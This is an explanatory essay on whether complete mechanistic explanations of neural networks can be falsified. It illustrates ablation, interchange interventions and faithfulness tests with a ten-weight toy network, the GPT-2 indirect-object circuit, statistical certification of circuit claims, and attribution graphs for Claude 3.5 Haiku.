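# Falsifiability of complete explanations of neural network computation

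## What a complete explanation would claim, and what could count against it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network and try to state the procedure it carries out. Most published work explains one behaviour of a language model or one component, but some aims to explain everything a network computes. Experimental results have contradicted many claims about single behaviours. It is less obvious what result would contradict an account of a whole network, or whether anyone learns much from an account that nothing could contradict.

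### Ten weights, written out

A neural network calculates with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. Large language models have billions of weights, but a network with ten is enough to show how the tests work. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of very small models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit. It includes a ten-weight network that reads two numbers from left to right and reports the position of the smaller one. ARC trained one version and wrote another by hand. Every weight in the handwritten version is +1 or −1, so the arithmetic is easy to follow.

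Two neurons, A and B, do the work. After the left number $x$ arrives,

$$A=\max(0,x),\qquad B=\max(0,-x),$$

and after the right number $y$ arrives they take new values,

$$A'=\max(0,\,y-A+B),\qquad B'=\max(0,\,A-B-y).$$

The score for "left" is $A'-B'$, the score for "right" is $B'-A'$, and the network gives the answer with the higher score. On the input (3, 5), A is 3 and B is 0. Then A′ is 2 and B′ is 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly answers "left".

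That describes the whole network exactly, for every pair of numbers. Anyone can do the same for a network of any size by printing its weights and wiring. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as the odd feature of the field. Researchers already know essentially everything about how a network is implemented, but they still can't say why a large one does what it does. A complete explanation therefore has to add something to this description.

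An explanation could add brevity. For the ten-weight network, the short version is "subtract the left number from the right and look at the sign", because $A'-B'$ always equals $y-x$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to this sort of compression, with the caveat that a zip file is also shorter than the original but no easier to understand. An explanation could also add prediction. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and unreadable as the network, so long as an algorithm can use it to estimate something about the network's behaviour. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* leans towards both, saying that among proofs about a network, the shorter ones with tighter bounds offer more insight.

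### One behaviour, one component, the whole computation

A complete explanation of a neural network covers all of its internal computation, on all inputs of a stated kind. A partial claim covers only some of that computation and doesn't have to account for the rest. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives two examples of the partial claims that have accumulated in the literature. "This circuit implements indirect-object identification" is about one behaviour, and a circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out that behaviour. "This head is an induction head" is about one component, a part of a language model that helps to continue a sequence that has occurred before.

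Some people in the field have stated in print that they aim for a complete explanation. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives the goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work" in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post from late 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of building something like an MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the promise of the field in nearly the same terms, and adds that research so far has dissected toy models or small fragments of larger ones. Others prefer to work toward a complete explanation piece by piece. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah calls understanding an entire network very hard, and proposes starting with tiny portions and growing outward from them.

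Gao concedes that there is no watertight definition of full understanding, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable because networks inherit detail from a very detailed world, and no human can hold it all. In the commenter's view, answering only one question at a time, with unlimited time to look things up, wouldn't help, because certainty about a single answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. The argument seems right about certainty, but it applies equally to a partial explanation presented as certain. Partial explanations avoid the objection by claiming less.

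Gao's defence is that progress can be measured without a definition. He also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics he and his colleagues can think of, so researchers fall back on weaker ones. This is awkward for the ambitious programme, but it supports testability because it means there are tests an account can fail.

### Claims that a network could contradict

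Take the claim that a certain neuron detects commas. It rules out a strong activation in a passage without commas, and it rules out silence when a comma appears. Anyone with access to the network can go and look. Now take the claim that the neuron contributes to language. The neuron can fire at everything, at nothing, or at the word "Tuesday", and the claim still stands. A claim is falsifiable when it rules out some possible observation, so that the observation would count against it. (Philosophers have argued for decades over degrees of testability, and over when a theory's defenders may repair it.)

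The worry that interpretability had too many claims like "contributes to language" goes back to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relied on intuition and attractive pictures where it needed hypotheses that could turn out wrong, and they presented two case studies.

Saliency maps are heatmaps laid over an image to mark the parts that mattered to a network's decision. Experimenters replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. People readily notice edges, so the maps looked right whether or not they had anything to do with the model.

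The other case concerned single neurons. One team had reported a neuron that tracked sentiment in a language network. Another team switched it off and found little effect on the network's ability to label sentiment. The neuron may well have tracked sentiment, but this result contradicted the natural inference that the network depended on it.

Morcos and Leavitt also showed how to improve a vague hypothesis by revising it in steps, each of which rules out more. The first version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where a DNN is a deep neural network and a feature-selective neuron is one that responds to a particular thing, such as curves. "Foundation" is too vague to test. The next version predicts that such neurons exist, which could be false, but finding a few would show very little. A better version predicts that switching them off lowers the network's accuracy.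 The strongest predicts that the drop in accuracy will be concentrated on images containing the feature, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads the feature over many neurons, in which case removing the spread-out pattern should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

Mechanistic work has mostly moved up this ladder since 2020, but it has not reached the top. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that causal methods produce weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. They list three problems: an intervention on one supposed feature can change several behaviours at once, the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features can appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. They conclude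 that many current mechanistic claims still fall short.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi went further and made falsifiability part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation. Such an explanation must be model-level (about the network, not the software around it), ontic (about things that really exist inside the network), causal-mechanistic (a chain of steps from cause to effect with no gaps) and falsifiable. Their paper has a paragraph on each of the first three conditions but none on falsifiability. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains it in one line, as the requirement that explanations yield testable predictions. Strictly applied, the definition disqualifies any account of a whole network that no result could contradict, however detailed. The definition doesn't help identify those accounts, so one has to look at the tests.

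### The basic tests, tried on ten weights

Comparing outputs is a weak test of an explanation, because two different procedures can give the same answers. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation's predictions match what the network does under a stated test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the match to hold for the intermediate activations at every layer as well as for the outputs. Checking that a step matters, and that it carries the information the explanation claims it does, requires changing something inside the network.

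Ablation removes a component, or replaces its activity with a neutral value, to see what changes. Suppose someone claims that A′ in the ten-weight network handles the cases where the right-hand number is larger. If A′ is set to zero, both scores on (3, 5) become 0 and the network can't choose. On (5, 3), A′ was already zero, B′ is 2, and the network still answers "right". The network fails only on the case that the claim assigns to A′. Failure on (5, 3) would have counted against the claim. Morcos and Leavitt point out that ablation shows what happens when a neuron is missing from a network that trained with it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a neuron at all. To test this, they had, in separate work, trained networks with a penalty against class-selective neurons, which respond to one category of image. The networks managed largely without these neurons and sometimes performed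 better.

An interchange intervention replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, to find out what information the component carries. Suppose an explanation claims that A and B together hold the left-hand number after the first step. We can test this by running the network on (3, 5) and, after the first step, replacing the values of A and B with those from a run on (8, 1), which are 8 and 0. If the claim is right, the network should behave as though it were comparing 8 with 5. It does. A′ becomes 0, B′ becomes 3, and the answer switches from "left" to "right".

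Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, define representation partly by something close to these two tests. If activations represent a property, removing the information about it should hurt the network's performance, and patching in information from elsewhere should cause errors in a predictable direction.

One successful swap proves little, so researchers run many and report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. With (3, 5) still as the base input, pasting in first-step activity from inputs that begin with 8, 4, 1 and 6 makes the network answer "right", "left", "left" and "right". The hypothesis that A and B store the left-hand number predicts all four answers, so its IIA is 100%. The rival hypothesis that they store only the number's sign predicts "left" every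 time, because all four numbers are positive, like 3, so its IIA is 50%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how high a false account would score on the same swaps.

Two other common measures are cross-entropy loss and KL divergence. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct answer, so lower is better. On (3, 5), the scores 2 and −2 convert to probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%, so the loss is 0.018. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. If an account predicted 50% for each answer on (3, 5), the KL divergence would be about 0.60.

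### Evidence from outside the explanation

These scores are weak evidence if the researcher adjusted the explanation until they came out well. Independent evidence consists of results that nobody used to construct or tune the explanation and that could have counted against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalize this distinction by writing $\mathbf{x}_T$ for the data an explanation $E$ was fitted to and $\mathbf{x}_I$ for data that its makers did not have at the time. They define accuracy as $P(\mathbf{x}_T\mid E)$, the probability of the old data if the explanation is right, and fruitfulness as $P(\mathbf{x}_I\mid E)$, the probability of the new data if it is right. The new data may resemble the old, but a critic can set a harder test by looking for inputs on which the explanation would be expected to fail.

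Held-out inputs are the simplest source of such evidence. Suppose someone studies the ten-weight network only on positive numbers. B is zero after the first step in every run, so they conclude that B does nothing at that stage. A colleague then tries (−4, −1). If the conclusion were right, B would stay at zero and the network would wrongly output "right". Instead, B is 4 and the network outputs "left".

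Lee and colleagues give a more realistic example. A translation model turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor", and one neuron drives the choice of "el". In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case it isn't. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two explanations, but no amount of data like the training data would.

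Comparing a network with a randomly initialised one tests whether a finding depends on what the network learned. Suppose the ten-weight network kept its layout but had random input weights, say 0.5 and −0.2. When the left-hand number is 3, A is 1.5 and B is 0, and doubling A recovers the 3. The claim that the first step stores the left-hand number is therefore true even of a network that has learned nothing. The further claim that the network then compares the stored number with the one on the right would be false for nearly any random choice of the remaining weights, so this claim, unlike the first, describes a result of training.

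When people call an explanation robust, they may mean that it passed tests it could have failed. They may also, perhaps without noticing, be describing an explanation built so that it could not fail any test. A printout of the ten weights scores perfectly on every ablation, interchange and held-out input because it specifies the network exactly. A saliency map that looks sensible even over random weights is protected for a different reason, which is that it would look sensible whatever the weights were. Either may have the same record of passes as an explanation that could have failed, but the record supports an explanation only if failure was possible.

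After a bad result, a researcher can also protect a claim by quietly weakening it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* guards against this by setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so any claim that misses its mark has failed in a specific way and can't be weakened unnoticed. The paper credits three of its most useful results to failures that the pass marks exposed. One was that attribution patching, a low-compute way to estimate the effects of interventions, gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training.

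In principle, a complete explanation should be easier to refute than a partial one. When a partial explanation fails on an input, its author can reply, often fairly, that the input was out of scope. The author of a complete explanation claims to cover all of the computation on all inputs of a stated kind, so one failure on an input of that kind is enough to refute it. If anything protects a complete explanation from refutation, it has to be the way the explanation was made, specifically how much freedom its author had to fit it to the network and whether the same freedom would have fitted any other network equally well.

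## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2: a partial explanation tested many times

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, completes one kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object, as most English speakers would. Few explanations of a language model have been tested as many times by other researchers.

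Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. They measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

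Those figures describe a choice between two names, and the circuit explains one name's lead over the other. The right name's average probability was only 49%, which means that much of the probability went to words that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for its own run of the task.

### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head carries information from earlier words to a later one, while an MLP works on one word position at a time. The proposed circuit uses 26 of the 144 heads, divided into seven groups. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

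At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Two other groups of heads together produce the same result. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, and induction heads, which normally help to continue a repeated sequence, use that information to find the position. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") read the result from the second "John" and make the three name mover heads attend less to that name. The name mover heads copy whatever name they attend to, so they mostly copy "Mary".

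Wang and colleagues tested several of these steps separately. To check that name movers copy, they passed names through the heads' copying weights. The same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested what the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position information differed reduced the lead at least 88% as much as tampering with the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Using sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. So the heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and very little about which name it was. Either result could have contradicted this fairly specific claim.

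The last two groups came as a surprise. Two negative name mover heads lower the right name's score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the lead shrank by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. The backups complicate any test by ablation, since removing a component can have little effect even when the model normally relies on it.

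### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on other sentences. These sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, none repeated, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to". The circuit is faithful if $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small, where $F(M)$ is the whole model's average lead and $F(C)$ is the circuit's. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the whole model's lead of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the lead.

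A circuit can be faithful and still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical procedures, either of which gives the answer. An account of just one would match the model perfectly until someone disabled it, at which point the model would carry on and the account would fail. The completeness criterion therefore requires circuit and model to stay alike when both lose the same set of heads $K$:

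$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{should be small for every } K\subseteq C.$$

There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A search that built $K$ step by step, making the gap as large as it could at each step, found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original lead (the same percentage as the faithfulness score, by coincidence). So for some removals, the circuit is almost useless for predicting what the model will do. Most of the damaging sets mixed heads from several groups and made no obvious sense.

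Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter after some set of other heads is removed. Every head passed, but removing the weakest changed the lead by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so it was the better account on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed it was incomplete, but under the step-by-step search both circuits did about equally badly.

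The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduced the two names and the one in which John gave something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the errors weren't caused just by adding a sentence. This is independent evidence, but not very strong, because someone who had never seen the circuit could have thought of the same test. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the explanation doesn't cover.

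The account leaves much unexplained even within its one task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running and didn't explain them, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They also couldn't say why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### Two re-examinations in 2024

The three criteria required gaps to be "small" or "high" but set no threshold for passing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned similar ideals into statistical tests with definite outcomes, and the indirect object circuit failed all three tests.

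Shi and colleagues' equivalence test requires the circuit to outperform the full model on about half of the sentences, within ten percentage points. The independence test knocks out the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. If the two are related, something relevant to the task lies outside the circuit. The minimality test removes one connection at a time and compares the effect with that of removing a randomly added connection, which presumably does nothing. In the indirect object circuit, they could remove about 20% of the connections with little effect on faithfulness.

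Two circuits that researchers had compiled into small models passed every test, so a circuit can meet the standard. But the standard is hard for a trained network to meet, because the independence test, given enough sentences, will detect even a slight trace of the task outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues also ran milder tests against random circuits. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and knocking it out did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size.

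One result cast doubt on the knockout test itself. Knocking out the circuit hurt performance more than knocking out the entire model, which makes little sense if the size of the damage measures the importance of what was removed. Shi and colleagues saw this effect when they replaced the knocked-out activity with activity from altered sentences, but not when they replaced it with zeros.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined that sensitivity to method by keeping the circuit fixed and varying the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues had obtained the 87% by ablating whole heads, replacing their outputs with averages and treating different word positions separately. Ablating individual connections raised the score substantially. Ablating at every word position lowered it, as did using activity from a single altered sentence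 instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. The test closest to the original hypothesis, which distinguished individual connections and word positions, gave a median score well above 100%.

The score even depended on whether the leads were averaged before or after being turned into percentages. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 100%, because the totals are equal. Taking each percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave much higher scores. Scores on single sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands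 of percent, presumably where the model's own lead was close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation method partly determines the task. Setting a head's output to zero also removes any signal that a name should come next, so a circuit must include the source of that signal to pass. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences keeps the signal, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Neither method is wrong, but a claim that a circuit is "87% faithful" rules out very little unless it specifies the test.

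### The price of certifying a mechanism

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish and how many interventions that takes.

One claim about the circuit is that swapping the outputs of a certain set of heads changes the model's answer more than 90% of the time. Many conceivable mechanisms would make this false. A few interventions would rule out those that behave very differently from the real mechanism, but others would be almost indistinguishable from it. The difficulty of establishing the claim depends on how closely the most similar of these mechanisms resembles the real one.

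He and colleagues measure closeness by the evidence that an experiment provides. Write $\theta$ for the real mechanism, $\theta'$ for a rival that falsifies the claim, and $P^a_\theta$ for the probabilities of the possible outcomes of intervention $a$. If a share $w_a$ of the interventions are of type $a$, the information distance is

$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right).$$

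The sum is the average evidence per intervention, in nats, for the real mechanism over the rival. The infimum gives its value for the closest rival (or the limit for ever closer ones), and the maximum is reached when the experimenter divides the interventions in the best way.

A certificate is a rule for deciding when to stop and assert the claim. At error level $\alpha$, it asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data helps, and a valid certificate will assert even a true claim with probability at most $\alpha$. If $D^*$ is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least

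$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions on average. With $\alpha=0.05$, the evidence has to reach odds of 20 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If each intervention contributes 0.01 nats, the experimenter needs about 300 of them.

He and colleagues ran a similar case on a small network they had trained themselves. The claim was that some set of at most three units had a success rate above 90%, and the best set's true rate was 94%. The distance between a 94% chance and a 90% chance is 0.0102 nats, so the test needs at least 293 interventions. Their certificate typically needed about 1,280, partly because it had to cover 42 candidate sets. At a true rate of 92%, the minimum rises to about 1,260, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

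### Two networks that no input-output test can separate

The distance between two different networks may be exactly zero for an experimenter who can only choose inputs and read outputs. A pair of four-unit networks shows this. The first is recurrent, and each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. The units are noisy and get this right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time. In both networks, the input is the starting state of unit 1. The output is the state, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain.

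The recurrent network looks as though it should mix everything together. After two steps, however, unit 1's starting state has reached the output by three routes and every other unit's by two. Pairs cancel in an odd-or-even count, so a single copy of the input is left, blurred by the errors of all four units. A unit that is right 78% of the time is wrong 22% of the time, a margin of 0.56, and margins multiply when errors accumulate independently:

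$$0.56\times0.60\times0.66\times0.70\approx0.155.$$

In the chain, the input passes through two copying steps with a margin of about 0.394 each, and $0.394^2$ is also about 0.155. In both networks, therefore, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the other units were doing at the start. A million trials would give the same statistics for either. Yet cutting any part of the first network off from the rest destroys some of its cause-and-effect structure, while in the chain one can cut the connections into the first unit at no cost, because it has none. (He and colleagues measure this with integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.)

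Recording one interior unit is enough to tell the two networks apart, and takes about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1. Recording all four takes about four trials. Reading the output after one step or three would also separate this pair, but He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this general type has a feed-forward twin for any chosen delay. Behavioural evidence therefore supports a claim about mechanism only as far as it can exclude the rival explanations, and sometimes it can't exclude them at all. Researchers who can record the network's interior are in a much better position to do so.

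### Circuit claims in larger models

For language models, He and colleagues returned to the indirect object task with an interchange intervention. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the repeated name, so the correct answer was "Mary" for one and "John" for the other. At the last word of the first prompt, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with the same heads' outputs on the second prompt. A swap succeeded if the model then scored the second prompt's answer above the first's. They define circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a stated threshold.

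They tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained from different random starting points.

| Model | Task accuracy | Circuit size at 90% | Success rate of that set | Median interventions to certify | Circuit size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 3 | 90.5% | 93,916 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 2 | 96.3% | 528 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 2 | 90.7% | 43,756 | 3 |
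| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 2 | 97.5% | 391 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 2 | 90.5% | 72,728 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 2 | 95.6% | 656 | 2 |

In GPT-2 small, the three heads were three of the four S-inhibition heads from 2022. This is good evidence for the original account of those heads, because He and colleagues used new sentences and a different intervention, and began their search from the effect of each of the 144 heads. The rest of the model keeps running during a swap, so the three heads only have to redirect the answer. Other heads still have to find and copy the name, so the result doesn't reduce the circuit from 26 heads to three.

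Some of the differences in circuit size reflect only small differences in success rate. Seed 21's size at the 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training because the best pair's success rate dipped from 95.8% to about 94% and then recovered. Its accuracy hardly changed over that period. GPT-2 small differs more from the other five, as its best pair of heads succeeds only 46.6% of the time.

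He and colleagues then audited seven newer models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks (indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions). Before the main experiment, they registered 224 claims of the form "at most $k$ heads suffice", each with its candidate sets and a prediction of how much computation it would take to test. They tested the 223 claims predicted to fit their computing budget and certified 220. For 89% of those, the computation used fell within the predicted range. All the certified sets also passed on a separate sample of prompts. Failing to certify the other three claims doesn't show that they were false, because the method can certify a claim but can't refute one.

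The 220 are a smaller success for conjecture than they appear. He and colleagues chose the claims after a pilot study and registered only those with a set of heads that had already cleared the threshold on the pilot prompts, so most were likely to be true. The audits do protect against being misled by a lucky sample. In the GPT-2 models, measuring every candidate set and taking the best score endorsed claims that were false by half a percentage point in 38% of cases with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certificates endorsed none of the false claims in 3,600 audits.

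Models with equal accuracy again had different circuits. Three Qwen2.5 models recall capital cities almost perfectly, but at the 90% threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models each need exactly three.

To say "exactly three", He and colleagues had to certify that some set of three heads suffices and that no smaller set does. The first claim requires only one set that works, and confirming such a set in the 0.5-billion-parameter model took 100 interventions. The second claim requires ruling out every smaller set. The model has 336 heads and therefore 56,280 pairs. Ruling out all the single heads took 800 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 114,148. Across the seven models, He and colleagues certified all 118 claims of the second kind that they tested.

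Researchers can still choose which heads to swap, and the largest search covered up to $10^{26}$ possible sets. To account for this, the certificates are based only on evidence gathered after the search has proposed a set. Swapping whole heads also prevents researchers from adjusting how they read the heads' activity. Researchers who allowed such adjustments have aligned an algorithm for this same task to networks with random weights.

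Every certified circuit claim is limited to a threshold, a set of prompt templates and a kind of intervention, and doesn't cover the rest of the model. The claim that three heads suffice to switch the capital city, for example, leaves open how those heads get their information, what the MLPs contribute, and what either does in an ordinary paragraph. These limits make the claims practical to test. By contrast, ruling out every set of three heads in the same small Qwen model would take more than twelve million interventions, two for each of over six million sets. A complete explanation has to rule out far more, because it implies that nothing outside its description affects the network's computation on any input it covers.

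## Attribution graphs: partial explanations with a measured remainder

Wang and colleagues explained what some of GPT-2 small's attention heads do and left its MLPs unexplained. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that breaks a model's MLPs into readable parts and takes its attention as given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Each explanation covers one output on one prompt, and the researchers measured part of what it leaves out.

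### A readable substitute for the MLPs

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so a reader learns very little from a list of active neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a second network that predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs using a much larger set of units called features. Training penalizes both prediction errors and feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word).

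In the version they used, a feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$, the feature activities $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'},$$

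where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and the $W$s are the transcoder's own weights.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. One test of this model is how often it predicts the same next token as the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement did so on 50% of prompts. The test set excluded the easiest cases because it contained only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors at one layer also feed into the next. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half the prompts can't be a full account of it.

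For a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model and record each MLP's output, $y^\ell$. They then add the error term $e^\ell=y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ to the transcoder's prediction, $\hat y^\ell$. They also freeze some scaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. The resulting model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

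With those values frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple multiplication. A source feature with activity $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to the input of a target feature, where $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 2 from "Dallas" features, 0.5 from features for the word "state" and 0.5 from error terms. Its total input is 3, and a sixth of that has no readable source. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the less influential ones, and the researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

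### From Dallas to Sacramento

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out the state and then the capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly.

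Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then identified the "California" features that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the state had played no part in the answer, Haiku should still have answered "Austin".

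Some of these results were close to inevitable. The connection from "Dallas" to "Texas" in the graph is calculated from how one feature's output affects the other's input while attention is frozen. The suppression experiment also freezes attention, so it nearly repeats the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such direct effects almost have to agree with the graph, and that for some choices of layer, agreement is guaranteed. Effects further down the chain can disagree with the graph because the model's own later layers produce them. The change to "Sacramento" is therefore much better evidence than the weakening of "Texas", and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output.

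The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They still had some freedom in choosing how strongly to intervene. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so they used negative multiples of its original value, and they often injected new features at well above their usual strength. Steering a model strongly enough towards California might make it answer "Sacramento" even if it usually relied on the shortcut.

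Some expectations did fail. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Their broader claim that the routes are separate held up better, because interfering with the last-digit route left the other mostly intact.

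Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to correct their own guess that Haiku chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. In their example, features for possible rhyming words were already active at the line break before that line, and changing those features changed how the line ended. They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

### What the error term does and doesn't measure

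The exact match between the patched-up model and Haiku is no evidence for the explanation, because $\hat y+(y-\hat y)=y$ whatever $\hat y$ is. A transcoder with no features would predict zero everywhere, so the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP. The graph would still be exact, but it would explain nothing about the MLPs. A transcoder with random features would also match exactly.

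The size of the error is informative because nothing guarantees that it will be small. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error, where zero would be a perfect copy, of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. They also measure how much of the influence on an output they can trace through features to the words of the prompt. For a sentence ending in "telephone" from a patent document, the figure was 61%, and the rest came from error terms. For the same sentence, the figure was 37% with an ordinary transcoder, whose features each contribute to only one layer.

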